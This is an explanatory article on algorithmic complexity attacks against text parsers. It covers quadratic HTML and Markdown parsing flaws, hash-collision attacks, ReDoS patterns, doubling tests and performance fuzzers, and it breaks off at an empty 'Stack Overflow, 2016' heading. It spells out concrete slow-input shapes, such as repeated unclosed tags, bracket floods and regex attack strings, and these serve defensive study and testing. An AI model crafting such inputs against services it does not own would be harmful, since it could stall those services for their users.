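# Algorithmic complexity attacks on text parsers and the effect of early length limits

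## What is an algorithmic complexity attack on a text parser?

An algorithmic complexity attack puts a computer out of service by sending it input that one of its algorithms handles unusually slowly. The input can be short. In 2022 Guido Vranken reported an example to the maintainers of the Python programming language. A Python program requests a page from a web server, and the server replies with a redirect, which tells the program to look for the page at another address. The host name in that address is thousands of characters long, and the program has to decode it before following the redirect. Python Security's *Slow IDNA decoding with large strings* reports that decoding 5,000 characters took 1 minute 10 seconds. Such a name is invalid because each dot-separated part of a domain name (a label) may have at most 63 characters. Python did enforce this limit, but only after the slow decoding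 work.

### Worst cases and growth rates

A parser is code that reads text and works out its structure, such as the parts of a web address or the tags of a web page. Two texts of the same length, n characters, can take very different amounts of work to parse. The typical case is the work needed for the texts that ordinary users send, and programmers usually have it in mind when they call code fast. The worst case is the most work that any text of length n can require.

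*SlowFuzz* (Petsios, Keromytis and colleagues, 2017) defines the vulnerability by the gap between a program's average and worst cases, and illustrates it with quicksort, a common sorting method. Quicksort picks one element, the pivot, divides the others into smaller and larger, and then treats each group in the same way. If the pivot falls near the middle each time, the sort takes about n log n steps. If the code always picks the first element and the list is already in order, each pass sets aside only one element, and the passes add up to n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 steps. In the paper's example, the code executed 37 lines to sort the numbers 8, 5, 3, 7, 9 and 52 lines to sort 1, 5, 3, 7, 9, a list of the same length but closer to sorted order. The SlowFuzz tool finds such lists by changing inputs at random and keeping those that take more steps to process. It does this without any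 information about how quicksort works, so an attacker may not need to understand the algorithm either.

The most important factor is how fast the worst-case running time grows with n, the length of the text. With linear growth, doubling the text doubles the time. With quadratic growth (n²), doubling the text quadruples the time, and with cubic growth (n³), it multiplies the time by eight. With exponential growth, usually illustrated by 2ⁿ, adding a single character doubles the time. Any growth faster than linear is called superlinear. Computer scientists write these rates as O(n), O(n²) and so on, a notation that drops constant factors.

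| Growth | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, n | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Quadratic, n² | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cubic, n³ | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Exponential, 2ⁿ | 1,024 | about 10³⁰ | about 10³⁰¹ |

At a billion steps a second, the quadratic algorithm needs a thousandth of a second for 1,000 characters, the cubic one needs a second, and the exponential one needs some 40 trillion years for just 100 characters. But the notation omits constant factors, which can be large. OSV's *PSF-2022-10* (2022), the advisory for the redirect flaw, classes Python's decoder as quadratic. The timings fit this, since doubling the input from 2,500 to 5,000 characters almost exactly quadrupled the time, from 17.7 to 70 seconds. At 1,000 characters the decoder already needed 2.9 seconds, or nearly three microseconds for each of the million steps in the table. By contrast,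 the developer guide for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs on servers, gives 1.3 seconds for a linear parser to read a 50-megabyte string of JSON, a common data format. Differences in machine and language hardly explain how that parser handles roughly 50,000 times as much text in less than half the time.

### Three conditions

An attack is possible only when the parser performs a superlinear operation, an attacker controls the text, and the text can reach that operation at sufficient length.

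Superlinear operations are common even in mature code. In *HotFuzz*, Blair, Mambretti and colleagues (2020) automatically searched the standard Java library and the 100 most popular add-on libraries in a public repository. They reported 26 such vulnerabilities in the standard library and 132 more across 47 of the others. These counts depend on a threshold, since the tool flags any method whose running time exceeds a preset value. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that this produces some false alarms and that the right threshold varies with the service. A delay of several milliseconds may be a vulnerability in a fast trading system but harmless in a web service that processes its requests in the background. An attacker does not need the exact worst-case input, only one that is slow enough to process. Developers can easily overlook vulnerable code. *ShadowProbe* (2026) attributes the difficulty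 of detecting it to subtle interactions between a program's structure, its inputs and the behaviour of the functions it calls.

An attacker can control the text without being a client of the victim. In the redirect case, the victim made the request and the reply contained the hostile text.

Limits on input length stop many attacks. Apache, a widely used web server, once joined repeated header fields (the named lines at the top of a web request) by a quadratic method, and someone published an attack on it in 1998. Apache kept the method but capped the number of fields at 100 by default, which made the delay too small to notice. Some limits are too high to prevent an attack. The Linux kernel limited the size of a table of network routes, but 400 packets a second could still overload a four-processor server. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) describes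 both cases. *SoK* (Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks on pattern matchers, notes that an attacker may also adjust the number of repetitions in a string to match the longest input that the system accepts.

*Exploiting Input Sanitization for Regex Denial of Service* (2023) adds a fourth condition, that the victim lacks sufficient mitigations, such as a timeout that protects other clients from a slow operation. This addition is sensible because a service that meets the other three conditions can still stay up if it stops the operation after a fixed time.

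### The attacker's cost and the victim's

The term goes back to Crosby and Wallach, who presented these attacks as a new class at the USENIX Security conference in 2003. They knew of isolated earlier cases. In 1996, for example, Simson Garfinkel found that nested tables on a web page made browsers do superlinear work. Crosby and Wallach attacked hash tables, which programs use to look up items by name and which slow down badly when an attacker picks names that all fall into the same slot. Programmers had long known about this worst case but relied on its being improbable. Crosby and Wallach pointed out that an attacker who chooses the input can cause it deliberately. Programming languages that prevent memory errors don't stop these attacks, because the program is doing exactly what its author wrote.

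Crosby and Wallach needed about an hour of computing to generate colliding strings, each 24 letters long, for two versions of the Perl language. They then loaded about 90,000 strings, roughly two megabytes of text, into the version they were made for. The older version took 6,506 seconds and the newer one 6,838, close to two hours in both cases. Each version took less than 2 seconds to load the strings made for the other, so the number and length of the strings can't explain the delay.

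The attacker also needs the hour of preparation only once, since the same strings collide on every machine that runs the same version. After that, the attacker only has to send text, which takes work proportional to n, while the victim's work grows with n². Doubling the number of strings therefore doubles the attacker's work and quadruples the victim's. Attacks on text parsers often take very little preparation. In the Node.js guide's example, a string of a hundred slashes and a line break blocks a badly written check of file paths.

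### Floods, bombs and expensive arithmetic

An ordinary flood overwhelms a server with the volume of its traffic, and each message takes the server roughly as much work as a legitimate one. Crosby and Wallach compared this with an algorithmic complexity attack on Bro, a program that watches network traffic for signs of intrusion. On their test machine, Bro could process about 1,200 arbitrary connection requests a second, or about 400 kilobits, but only 24 a second when the requests were chosen to collide in one of its tables. A stream of these chosen requests at 16 kilobits a second, less than a dial-up modem could carry, saturated the processor within seven minutes. In the most effective version of the attack, Bro missed 71% of the traffic it was supposed to inspect. Defences that look for unusual volume are unlikely to detect an attack at such a low rate.

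The standard catalogue of software flaws is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It lists algorithmic complexity and network amplification, in which small messages provoke large volumes of traffic, as separate entries under asymmetric resource consumption. *CWE-407* covers algorithms with an inefficient worst case that an attacker can trigger, and gives "quadratic complexity" as an alternative name. A narrower entry beneath it, *CWE-1333*, covers regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns. Attacks on regular expression matching are called ReDoS, short for regular expression denial of service.

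MITRE rates the likelihood of exploitation as low for the general class and high for the narrower one. Research on ReDoS has not settled how much weight to give the high rating. *An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools* (Mahassadi, Khoury and colleagues, 2026) examined the reports in the US National Vulnerability Database and found ReDoS flaws much more likely to be exploited than others. But Bhuiyan and colleagues found almost no studies that tested whether anyone could use such flaws against real systems. They count two well-known outages from slow pattern matching, at Stack Overflow in 2016 and Cloudflare in 2019, and neither involved an attacker.

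A compression bomb is a small file that expands to an enormous size when a program unpacks it. Some writers count it as an algorithmic complexity attack, and Blair and colleagues extend the term to memory, storage and network bandwidth. But the mechanism is different, because the program can run out of memory even if it unpacks the file in time proportional to the output. A length check on the compressed file does not help, so the program has to limit the unpacked size. For a parser that reads the unpacked text, n is the length after expansion.

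Finally, some operations require a lot of computation however they are programmed. Crosby and Wallach give the example of the decryption a server performs when it opens a secure connection, which a hostile client can request repeatedly. Researchers had proposed that servers make each client solve a small puzzle first, so that the client has to do work too. Crosby and Wallach considered this reasonable for decryption, where the work is unavoidable, but not for something like laying out a table, which is slow only because the programmer chose a poor algorithm.

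### Why one slow call can stall every user

The damage from a single slow call depends on how the server divides its time. Apache traditionally gives each client a separate thread, a sequence of instructions that the operating system can pause to run another. If one client's request takes a minute, the others still get their turns. Node.js handles many clients with very few threads. One of them, the event loop, runs the program's JavaScript for every client, one piece at a time, finishing each before starting the next. This uses less memory and requires less switching than running many threads, and it works well as long as each piece is small.

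Python offers the same design in its asyncio library. Python's *Developing with asyncio* gives the example of a 1-second calculation that delays every other task in the loop by 1 second. Processing the 5,000-character host name instead would make every user of the process wait 70 seconds. At 100 requests a second, 7,000 requests would pile up behind one redirect. A timer running as another task in the same loop cannot interrupt the call, because the timer also has to wait.

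Adding threads makes the attack harder but does not prevent it. Node.js runs certain heavy tasks on a small pool of extra threads, and according to its guide, an attacker can block a pool of k threads with k slow requests. A second processor does not necessarily help. Crosby and Wallach's test machine had two, but Bro ran in a single thread and could use only one.

### Where a length check can go

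Of the three conditions for an attack, length is usually the easiest to remove. The Node.js guide recommends that developers reject over-long input to complex tasks. The worst case is then the time taken on the longest input they accept, which they can measure. Such a check is an early limit if it runs before any superlinear work on the text begins. It can apply to a whole document or to each unit, meaning the piece of text that one slow operation works on, such as a label, header, tag or number. For example, the copy of Python's decoder in the code of Chromium, the browser project behind Google Chrome, now rejects any label over 1,024 characters before it starts to decode. Late truncation, which shortens text after the parser has finished with it, leaves parsing time unbounded.

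The order of parsing and shortening text also matters in LLM agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions, such as fetching a web page, and reads the results. Strangers write much of the text these programs receive. If an agent parses an entire page before shortening the result to a length the model can read, the shortening does nothing to limit the processor time an attacker can use up during parsing.

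## Why do some parsers take quadratic time?

A parser takes linear time if it reads each character once and does a fixed amount of work on it. Quadratic time usually means that the code reads the same characters again and again. Programmers rarely write such a loop on purpose. One of the two loops tends to sit inside a library call, such as a search for the next `>` or a conversion to lower case, which fills one line of the program and looks like a single step. Written out in full, the simplest case is a rescan of the remaining text from every position:

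```
for i from 1 to n:
    for j from i to n:
        read character j
```

The first pass reads n characters, the second n − 1, and so on down to 1, for a total of n(n + 1)/2 reads, or 500,500 for a text of 1,000 characters. Real parsers more often start a new scan at each unit than at each character. If the text consists of m units of u characters each, so that n = mu, the scans read a total of u × m(m + 1)/2 characters, or about n²/(2u). A megabyte of two-character units therefore requires five times as much scanning as a megabyte of ten-character units.

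In cmark, a C parser for Markdown, which uses asterisks for emphasis and square brackets for links, one function found the first character in a line that was not a space. Each time the function was called again, it repeated the search from the same starting point, although the earlier call had already found the answer. An attacker could trigger many such calls with complex, deeply nested indentation. Li, Liu and Meng (2021), in *Understanding and Detecting Performance Bugs in Markdown Compilers*, class this as unoptimised code, which can be fixed by storing the position.

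### Closing marks that never come

Many units of text have an opening and a closing mark. When a parser meets the opening mark it looks ahead for the closing one, and if an attacker leaves out every closing mark, each search runs to the end of the text. Python's html.parser, the standard library's parser for web pages, behaved like this when it reached the end of a page that contained unfinished tags:

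```
at each "<":
    try to read a whole tag
    if the text ends first:
        search the rest of the text for ">"
        if there is none:
            output the text up to the next "<" as plain text
            continue from that "<"
```

Suppose a text consists of `<a ` repeated m times, where each repeat is three characters including the space. The parser tries to read the first `<a` as a tag and treats everything after it as attributes until the text ends. It then restarts at the second `<a`, only three characters further on, and reads nearly the whole text again. Scanning once from each `<a` means reading 3m(m + 1)/2 characters in total.

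*Fix quadratic complexity in processing special input in HTMLParser* (Storchaka, 2025) removed the flaw and added ten test strings that had each taken about an hour to parse and now take a fraction of a second. The shortest string repeats `<a ` 120,000 times, which makes 360,000 characters and, by the formula, about 22 billion character reads. The longest repeats `<!doctype` 4.2 million times, which makes 37.8 million characters and about 79 trillion reads. If both took an hour, the parser read characters several thousand times faster in the longest string. This is probably because Python searches for a single `>` with highly optimised machine code, while it reads a tag by matching a pattern of attribute names and values.

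Both strings exploit quadratic code, but on many services only the first would be worth sending for an attacker. Because the time grows with the square of the length, a tenth of the first string, 36,000 characters, would still occupy the processor for about 36 seconds. The `<!doctype` string, cut to 360,000 characters, would take only a third of a second.

Storchaka's repair follows the HTML5 specification's rules for a page that ends too early and sets no maximum length. The parser closes an unfinished comment at the end of the text and drops an unfinished tag. Either way, the first unfinished unit uses up all the remaining text, leaving nothing to scan again. The parser now returns nothing for a fragment such as `<a foo='bar'`, which it used to return as text. Larson (2025), in *[CVE-2025-6069] HTMLParser quadratic complexity when processing malformed inputs*, announced the flaw under its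 number in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and rated its severity medium.

Markdown is even more exposed to missing closing marks, because no Markdown text is invalid. Two asterisks may open a stretch of bold text or may just be two asterisks, and the parser often can't tell until it has read further. Most parsers try the special meaning first and, if no closing mark turns up, go back and treat the characters as plain text. This method of trying a choice and returning to it after a failure is called backtracking. For square brackets it looks like this:

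```
at each "[" at position i:
    search from i + 1 to the end for "]"
    if there is none:
        treat "[" as plain text
```

A parser that searches the rest of the text for a `]` after each `[` takes (n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 0 = n(n − 1)/2 steps on a text of n opening brackets, or just under 50 million for 10,000 brackets. This simple case is easy to fix. If there is no `]` after the first bracket, there is none after any later bracket, so the parser only has to record that the first search failed and skip the others.

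Emphasis is harder because there are several kinds of mark. Suppose the parser looks back from each closing mark for an opening mark of the same kind. An attacker writes n/2 words that begin with an asterisk, followed by n/2 words that end with an underscore. Each underscore looks back past all the asterisks and finds no partner, which takes n²/4 steps in total. To avoid repeating these searches, the parser has to record how far back it has already looked without finding a match. It needs a separate record for each kind of mark, because a failed search for an underscore doesn't rule out an opening asterisk.

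Li and colleagues examined 49 known performance bugs from four Markdown parsers and from the discussions of CommonMark, the specification these parsers follow. They identified the causes of 39, and 25 of these involved an algorithm with a superlinear worst case. Links accounted for 11 bugs, more than any other feature, and emphasis accounted for 8. They also found four performance bugs in cmark and three in cmark-gfm, GitHub's version of cmark with additions such as tables.

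A parser's speed on ordinary text does not predict its speed on hostile input. The developers of cmark compared it with hoedown, another parser written in C, whose own developers advertised it as protected against every denial-of-service attack. Hoedown was slightly faster on their normal benchmark, taking 0.21 seconds to cmark's 0.29. But on 50,000 opening brackets, a letter and 50,000 closing brackets, hoedown took 17.84 seconds and cmark took 0.07. The test comes from a competitor and used old versions, but anyone could repeat it with a one-line command.

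### Copying a growing string

In many programming languages a program cannot extend a string in place. To add a piece to the end, it makes a new string and copies everything into it.

```
buffer = ""
for each piece of c characters:
    buffer = buffer + piece
```

Suppose a text of n characters arrives in m pieces of c characters each, and the parser copies all the text received so far each time a piece arrives. It then copies c + 2c + … + mc = c × m(m + 1)/2 characters in total, or roughly n²/(2c).

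Python's html.parser could take quadratic time when a program fed it a page in pieces, as programs often do when a page arrives over a network. If a piece ended in the middle of a tag or comment, the parser kept the unfinished part, joined the next piece to it and started again from the opening mark. It therefore copied and rescanned the growing buffer at every call. The 2025 repair did not fix this because it only changed what happens at the end of the text. Storchaka (2026) fixed the flaw on 4 July 2026 in *Fix quadratic complexity in incremental parsing in HTMLParser*, and the Python Software Foundation (2026) published the flaw as CVE-2026-15308 five days later.

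The new code puts incoming pieces in a list. After a failed scan, it does not join the pieces and scan again until the buffer has doubled in length. The lengths it scans therefore at least double each time, and a series such as 1 + 2 + 4 + … + N adds up to less than 2N. One more scan when the program closes the parser brings the total to less than 3N. Storchaka's test sends a single comment containing 12.8 million characters, in 200,000 pieces of 64 characters. The old method would have scanned about 1.3 trillion characters, and the new one scans fewer than 40 million. The new method can delay parsing, because if the closing mark arrives just after a failed scan, the parser does not detect it until the buffer has doubled or the program closes the parser.

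Converting text to lower case also copies it, which is easier to overlook. Go's *html/template*, a package for building web pages in the Go programming language, had to find the ends of special elements such as scripts. Because tag names may contain capitals, the code made a lower-case copy of the whole buffer at every call, searched it and discarded it. A user who analysed the problem on Go's issue tracker counted 4,320 such calls in one run and suggested either keeping the lower-case copy or converting letters only as the search reached them. The replacement code makes no copy, and it cut a benchmark's time from 19.3 milliseconds to 0.53. Developers normally write their own templates, so the slowdown was more a nuisance than an opportunity for attackers.

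Until the fix for CVE-2024-45338, x/net/html, the Go project's parser for web pages, converted entire strings to lower case just to compare them with words of a few letters. This was dangerous because the parser reads text written by strangers. One such comparison takes linear time, but the total can become quadratic if the parser repeats it on the same long string. Go's vulnerability record lists, among the affected functions, the one that checks for places where ordinary HTML resumes inside an embedded formula or drawing, and a parser has to make this check for tag after tag. If an attacker spends half of an n-character page on one long attribute value and the other half on tags of u characters, the parser can end up copying n/2 characters n/(2u) times, or n²/(4u) characters in all. The fixed code calls a standard function that ignores case while it compares, makes no copy, and can stop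 at the first letter that differs.

### A deep stack of open elements

An HTML parser keeps a stack of the elements that it has opened and not yet closed. Some rules oblige it to look through this stack. When a `<div>` tag opens a new block, for instance, the specification requires the parser to check whether a paragraph is still open and, if so, to close it. On a page made up of nothing but `<div>` tags there is no paragraph to find, and each check goes all the way down:

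```
at each "<div>":
    for each element on the stack, from the top down:
        stop if it is an open paragraph
    put the new div on the stack
```

For the nth tag, the parser checks the n − 1 earlier ones, so n tags require n(n − 1)/2 checks in total. A page of one million characters can hold 200,000 such tags, which require about 20 billion checks.

Here, a programmer who follows the specification faithfully gets quadratic code. The maintainers of Go's *html* package described several of the specification's algorithms as quadratic by design and decided against complicated workarounds. They instead limited the stack to 512 elements, reasoning that legitimate pages rarely nest so deeply. Each tag can then cause at most 512 checks, so the total grows in proportion to the number of tags. Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2025-47911 and gives 0.45.0 as the version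 that introduced the limit. Browsers have similar limits. A discussion cited in WordPress' *HTML Processor may error processing nested HTML structures* gives 513 levels for Chrome and Firefox and 512 for Safari, after which the browser places new elements side by side.

Li and colleagues identified how developers fixed 28 bugs in Markdown parsers. Thirteen of the fixes imposed a limit, such as a maximum nesting depth, beyond which the parser treats the rest as plain text. The CommonMark specification sets no such limits, so a parser with one departs from it on unusual but legitimate documents.

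A parser that limits depth can still take quadratic time in other ways. Under a rule called the Noah's Ark clause, the HTML specification lets a parser keep at most three identical formatting tags, such as bold, on its list of those still in force. To apply the rule, the Go parser compared each new tag with the earlier ones, checking every attribute of one against every attribute of the other. For e earlier tags with a attributes each, that is up to e × a² comparisons for one new tag. The fix for CVE-2026-25680, also in Go's *html* package, describes this as roughly cubic. Relative to the length of the page, however, the growth is quadratic, because e tags with a attributes each need text proportional to ea and about (ea)²/2 comparisons in total. Even with a depth limit, an attacker could cause this growth using a handful of tags with thousands of attributes. The parser now sorts the attributes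 first and compares the two lists in order, so a pair of tags needs at most a comparisons instead of a².

### The doubling test

A tester who suspects one of these patterns can measure the growth rate without reading the code. Suppose that the running time T(n) is roughly c × nᵏ, where c is a constant. Doubling the input multiplies the time by 2ᵏ, the constant cancels, and the exponent is

k = log₂(T(2n) / T(n)).

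When the input length doubles, a parser's running time doubles if it is linear, quadruples if it is quadratic, and grows eightfold if it is cubic. The time for Python's domain-name decoder rose from 17.7 to 70 seconds, a ratio of 3.95. This gives an exponent of 1.98, which is nearly quadratic.

Comparing a parser's running time on one input with its time on another twice as long can be misleading, because a fixed startup time can hide quadratic growth. For example, a parser might take 0.05 seconds to start up, plus 0.1 microseconds times n² for an input of length n.

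| Characters | Time | Ratio to the line above | Estimated exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.075 s | | |
| 1,000 | 0.15 s | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.45 s | 3.00 | 1.58 |
| 4,000 | 1.65 s | 3.67 | 1.87 |
| 8,000 | 6.45 s | 3.91 | 1.97 |

On the first doubling, this quadratic parser looks linear because the start-up time hides the quadratic growth. The tester has to keep doubling the input length until the estimated exponent settles. An algorithm that takes n log n steps gives an exponent of about 1.14 between 1,000 and 2,000 characters, so an exponent slightly above 1 is not a concern. With exponential growth, the estimate rises with every doubling.

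Clock time is also a noisy measure because it varies with whatever else the processor is doing. Petsios and colleagues found it unreliable for detecting small increases, so they counted executed instructions instead. A tester who can do the same gets a less noisy ratio from shorter inputs.

The larger difficulty is that the test measures growth only for the kind of text the tester thought of. Ordinary web pages of increasing length would have given an exponent near 1 for html.parser, even though it took an hour on repeated `<a `. A person or program has to find the kind of text that slows the parser before the test can reveal the problem.

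### Automated search

People have found most of these flaws by hand. Automated tools found only 5 of the 49 Markdown bugs. Guido Vranken reported Python's slow domain-name decoder and two of the flaws in Go's HTML parser, one of which Jakub Ciolek reported independently.

The automated alternative is fuzzing, which means running a program on many altered inputs and watching for trouble. Ordinary fuzzers keep an altered input if it reaches code that no earlier input reached. This works poorly for finding slow inputs, because repeating a loop more times reaches no new code. SlowFuzz, a tool by Petsios and colleagues, instead selects inputs by how many instructions the program executes. It can also record which kinds of change and which positions in the input have given good results before, and by default it favours these half the time.

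After a million rounds on 64-byte inputs, SlowFuzz reached about 84% of the theoretical worst case for a simple quicksort. On four real systems' versions of quicksort, it caused slowdowns ranging from 8.7% for NetBSD to 3.34 times for Apple's, while a search for inputs that reach new code never exceeded 5%. SlowFuzz also produced compressed files of at most 250 bytes that bzip2 took about 0.2 seconds to unpack, some 300 times longer than SlowFuzz's early attempts. It did less well against a PHP hash table, making 20 of 64 keys collide after 40 hours, although the attack was already public and anyone could construct colliding keys with a little algebra. Gradual improvement apparently works best when inputs close to the worst case are already a little slow.

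To test a single function with SlowFuzz, someone must first write a small program that turns raw bytes into the function's arguments. HotFuzz, which Blair and colleagues used to search Java libraries, generates this code automatically. They estimate that their experiments would otherwise have required about 400,000 hand-written programs. HotFuzz creates small random values of the types a method accepts, then combines those that make the method run longest to produce new ones. Starting with random values worked better than starting with zeros and empty strings. HotFuzz then reruns each suspected case on an ordinary Java system to exclude delays caused by its own measurements, which left fewer than 300 cases for people to check. It also found five flaws that the organisers of a research programme at DARPA, the US military research agency, had planted in test software.

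Neither tool uses the grammar of its input, and random changes to a Markdown text mostly destroy its structure. Li and colleagues therefore gave their fuzzer, MdPerfFuzz, a grammar of Markdown. It breaks a text into a tree of links, bold passages and so on, and replaces whole branches. For example, it can replace the link inside the bold passage `**[demo](url)**` with a piece of code. Like its predecessor PerfFuzz, it counts how often the program takes each step from one block of its code to another. It keeps any input that gives a single step its highest count so far, even if the total running time does not increase. This helps the search get past a fairly slow input when every small change to it makes the program run faster.

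MdPerfFuzz reports an input when the parser's total step count is more than five standard deviations above the average for normal texts. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, at most 1/5², or 4%, of normal texts can be that far from the average. Over thousands of trials, this bound could still allow many false reports. Different inputs also often expose the same bug, so the tool merges reports in which the parser took nearly the same steps in nearly the same proportions. In six-hour runs on three C parsers with 200-byte inputs, merging reduced 2,541 reports to 14.

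Li and colleagues then built texts thousands of characters long from the same patterns, and only 7 of the 14 cases remained slow. In the others, the developers had already set a limit. Short texts could still cause the worst case, but the limit prevented further slowdown on long ones. In a doubling test, the exponent would be near 2 and then drop once the text passed the limit.

On the same parsers and in the same time, PerfFuzz found four real bugs and SlowFuzz found two. Li and colleagues also report that their inputs caused an average slowdown 41% greater than SlowFuzz's. That figure seems to compare an average over three parsers with an average over two, because SlowFuzz crashed on the third. For the two parsers that both tools completed, the advantage is about 82%. With so few bugs and parsers, the bugs themselves matter more than the ranking.

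Li and colleagues condensed the fuzzer's slow inputs into 45 patterns and tried these, without further fuzzing, on parsers in other languages and on applications such as GitLab, a code-hosting service. They counted 209 more bugs. Parsers by different programmers in different languages failed on the same texts because their programmers had implemented the same features in the same way. The count is uncertain because the method for merging duplicates did not work on these programs. The paper's total of 216 new bugs also includes all 7 from the C parsers, although its account of that experiment describes only 4 as new. Some parsers offer security settings, which varied in their effect. They reduced php-commonmark's bugs from 19 to none, while Parsedown had 8 with or without them.

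All these tools search among very short inputs, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. At 200 bytes, even the worst Markdown input took only about seven times as many steps as a normal one, which no user would notice. The tools find a pattern that slows the parser, but someone still has to lengthen it and measure how parsing time grows. Language models have begun to help with the work that follows. Storchaka's July 2026 fix lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as a co-author, although this is not evidence that the model found the flaw.

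## Why can a regular expression take exponential time?

A backtracking parser takes quadratic time on unmatched brackets because each bracket starts one search and no search is longer than the text. The time grows much faster when each choice leads to more choices and the parser has to try every combination, which can happen with a regular expression of only five characters.

A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of texts. Most characters stand for themselves, so `cat` describes only the text "cat". A few have special meanings. A dot stands for any character, usually excluding line breaks. An asterisk means the item before it may occur any number of times, including none, and a plus sign means the item before it occurs one or more times. A vertical bar separates alternatives, a dollar sign stands for the end of the text, and parentheses group several items into one. For example,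 the pattern `(ha)+` describes "ha", "haha", "hahaha" and so on. Programmers use regular expressions to check that an email address looks plausible, find links in a page or remove surplus spaces.

### Counting the attempts

A matcher is the component that compares a pattern with a text. Suppose a matcher must decide whether the pattern `a*a*` describes all of the text `aaab`. The pattern allows any number of a's followed by any number of a's, so the b rules out a match. A backtracking matcher rejects the text only after trying every way the pattern could match the a's.

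The left loop, `a*`, first takes all three a's, which leaves none for the right loop. The matcher expects the text to end there but finds the b. It returns to its last choice and shortens the left loop to two a's. The right loop now takes the third a, and the matcher runs into the b again. It continues until it has tried every combination:

| a's taken by the left loop | a's taken by the right loop | Attempts |
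|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, then 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2, then 1, then 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 3, then 2, then 1, then 0 | 4 |

That makes 10 attempts. For k a's the total is 1 + 2 + … + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, which is quadratic.

The pattern `(aa*)*` puts one loop inside another. The inner part, `aa*`, matches one or more a's, and the outer loop repeats it any number of times. The matcher can therefore divide the a's into groups in many ways. On `aaab` it tries groups of 3, 2+1, 2, 1+2, 1+1+1, 1+1, 1 and then no group at all, and each attempt fails at the next character.

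These are 8 attempts, or 2³. The matcher can divide all k a's into groups in 2ᵏ⁻¹ ways, because it can either start a new group or continue the current one at each of the k − 1 gaps between them. The attempts that stop before the last a are the same ones it would make with k − 1 a's, and there are also 2ᵏ⁻¹ of these. The total is therefore 2ᵏ, which doubles with each additional a.

| Number of a's before the b | `a*` | `a*a*` | `(aa*)*` |
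|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 231 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 31 | 496 | 1,073,741,824 |

A matcher that makes 100 million attempts a second takes about 11 seconds to reject 30 a's followed by a b with the pattern `(aa*)*`. With 40 a's it takes three hours, and with 50 it takes more than four months. On three a's, this pattern needs fewer attempts than the quadratic pattern, so a test on very short texts would not reveal the danger.

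### Ambiguity

All three patterns in the table match the same texts, those containing only a's, but they differ in how many ways they can match a given text. *Regular Expression Denial of Service Induced by Backreferences* (2026) calls this number the degree of ambiguity. A run of n a's matches `a*` in one way and `a*a*` in about n ways, because the boundary between the two loops can fall anywhere. It matches `(a|a)*` in 2ⁿ ways, because each a can match either alternative.

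When no match exists, the matcher also tries combinations that cover only part of the text. `a*a*` can match the whole text in n ways, but including these partial combinations makes the number of attempts quadratic in n.

*Static Detection of DoS Vulnerabilities in Programs that use Regular Expressions* (Wüstholz, Olivo et al., 2017) gives a general test for exponential running time. It treats a pattern as a diagram of states, each a position the matcher can reach in the pattern. Matching takes exponential time if the matcher can leave a state and return to it by two different routes while reading the same piece of text, and can still fail afterwards. Each additional copy of that text doubles the number of ways the matcher can reach the state.

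One example is a pattern that a Java program uses to detect comments made up of blank lines. The pattern allows repeated groups of some spaces, a line break and some more spaces. A space between two line breaks can belong to the end of one group or the start of the next. A comment with 30 line breaks separated by single spaces and followed by a word therefore gives the matcher hundreds of millions of combinations to try.

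The cost is quadratic if the matcher can stay in one loop or move on to a later loop that accepts the same text. Let T(k) be the work left when the matcher is in the earlier loop and k copies of the repeated piece remain. It can read one copy and stay, which leaves T(k − 1), or read one copy and move to the later loop, where it may have to read the other k − 1 copies. Counting one step for each copy it reads,

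T(k) ≥ T(k − 1) + k + 1,

which adds up to about k²/2.

Each further loop that accepts the same characters raises the exponent by one. With d such loops in a row, the matcher has to choose d lengths that add up to at most k. There are (k + 1)(k + 2)…(k + d)/d! ways to do this, which grows like kᵈ. For 20 a's, that is 231 attempts with two loops, 1,771 with three and 10,626 with four. Loops that accept different characters do not raise the exponent. In `a*b*`, the second loop cannot match any of the a's, so a run of a's that ends in the wrong character takes only linear time.

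*Analyzing Catastrophic Backtracking Behavior in Practical Regular Expression Matching* (2014) proves that the time a failed match takes always grows either polynomially or exponentially with input length. When the growth is polynomial, an algorithm can compute the exponent from the pattern alone.

Counting the loops in a pattern can give the wrong exponent, because most matchers search for a match anywhere in the text. If they fail from the first character, they start again from the second. *Static Analysis for Regular Expression Exponential Runtime via Substructural Logics (Extended)* (2014) models this by adding `.*` at both ends of the pattern. The added loop at the front can overlap with a loop in the pattern, so a pattern with a single loop can take quadratic time.

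### The shape of an attack string

Wüstholz and colleagues describe an attack string as a prefix, a core repeated k times and a suffix. The prefix brings the matcher to the ambiguous part of the pattern, each copy of the core adds more combinations, and the suffix makes them all fail.

One example program checks the addresses of products in a shop with the pattern `www\.shoppers\.com/.+/.+/.+/`, where `\.` means an actual dot. An attacker can write `www.shoppers.com/` as the prefix, a long row of slashes as the core and an x as the suffix. All three `.+` loops accept slashes, so the work grows with the cube of the number of slashes. Without the prefix, the matcher would reject the text at its first character, and without the x it would accept the text after a few steps, because the text would end in a slash as the pattern requires.

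Two texts of the same length can therefore differ enormously in cost. Take the pattern `(aa*)*` and texts of 31 characters, and require the pattern to cover the whole text:

| Text | Attempts |
|---|---|
| 31 a's | 1 |
| b, then 30 a's | 1 |
| 15 a's, b, then 15 a's | 32,768 |
| 30 a's, then b | 1,073,741,824 |

The matcher accepts a string of 31 a's on its first attempt, without backtracking. If a b comes early, the run of a's before it is short and can be divided into groups in only a few ways. If the b comes at the end, the matcher tries a billion ways of dividing the a's before it fails.

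An algorithm published by Ken Thompson in 1968 avoids this work by following all the possibilities at once, and it takes linear time. Many programming languages have nevertheless used backtracking. Bhuiyan and colleagues explain that backtracking makes it easy to add features such as backreferences, which require a later part of the text to repeat an earlier part.

### Stack Overflow, 2016

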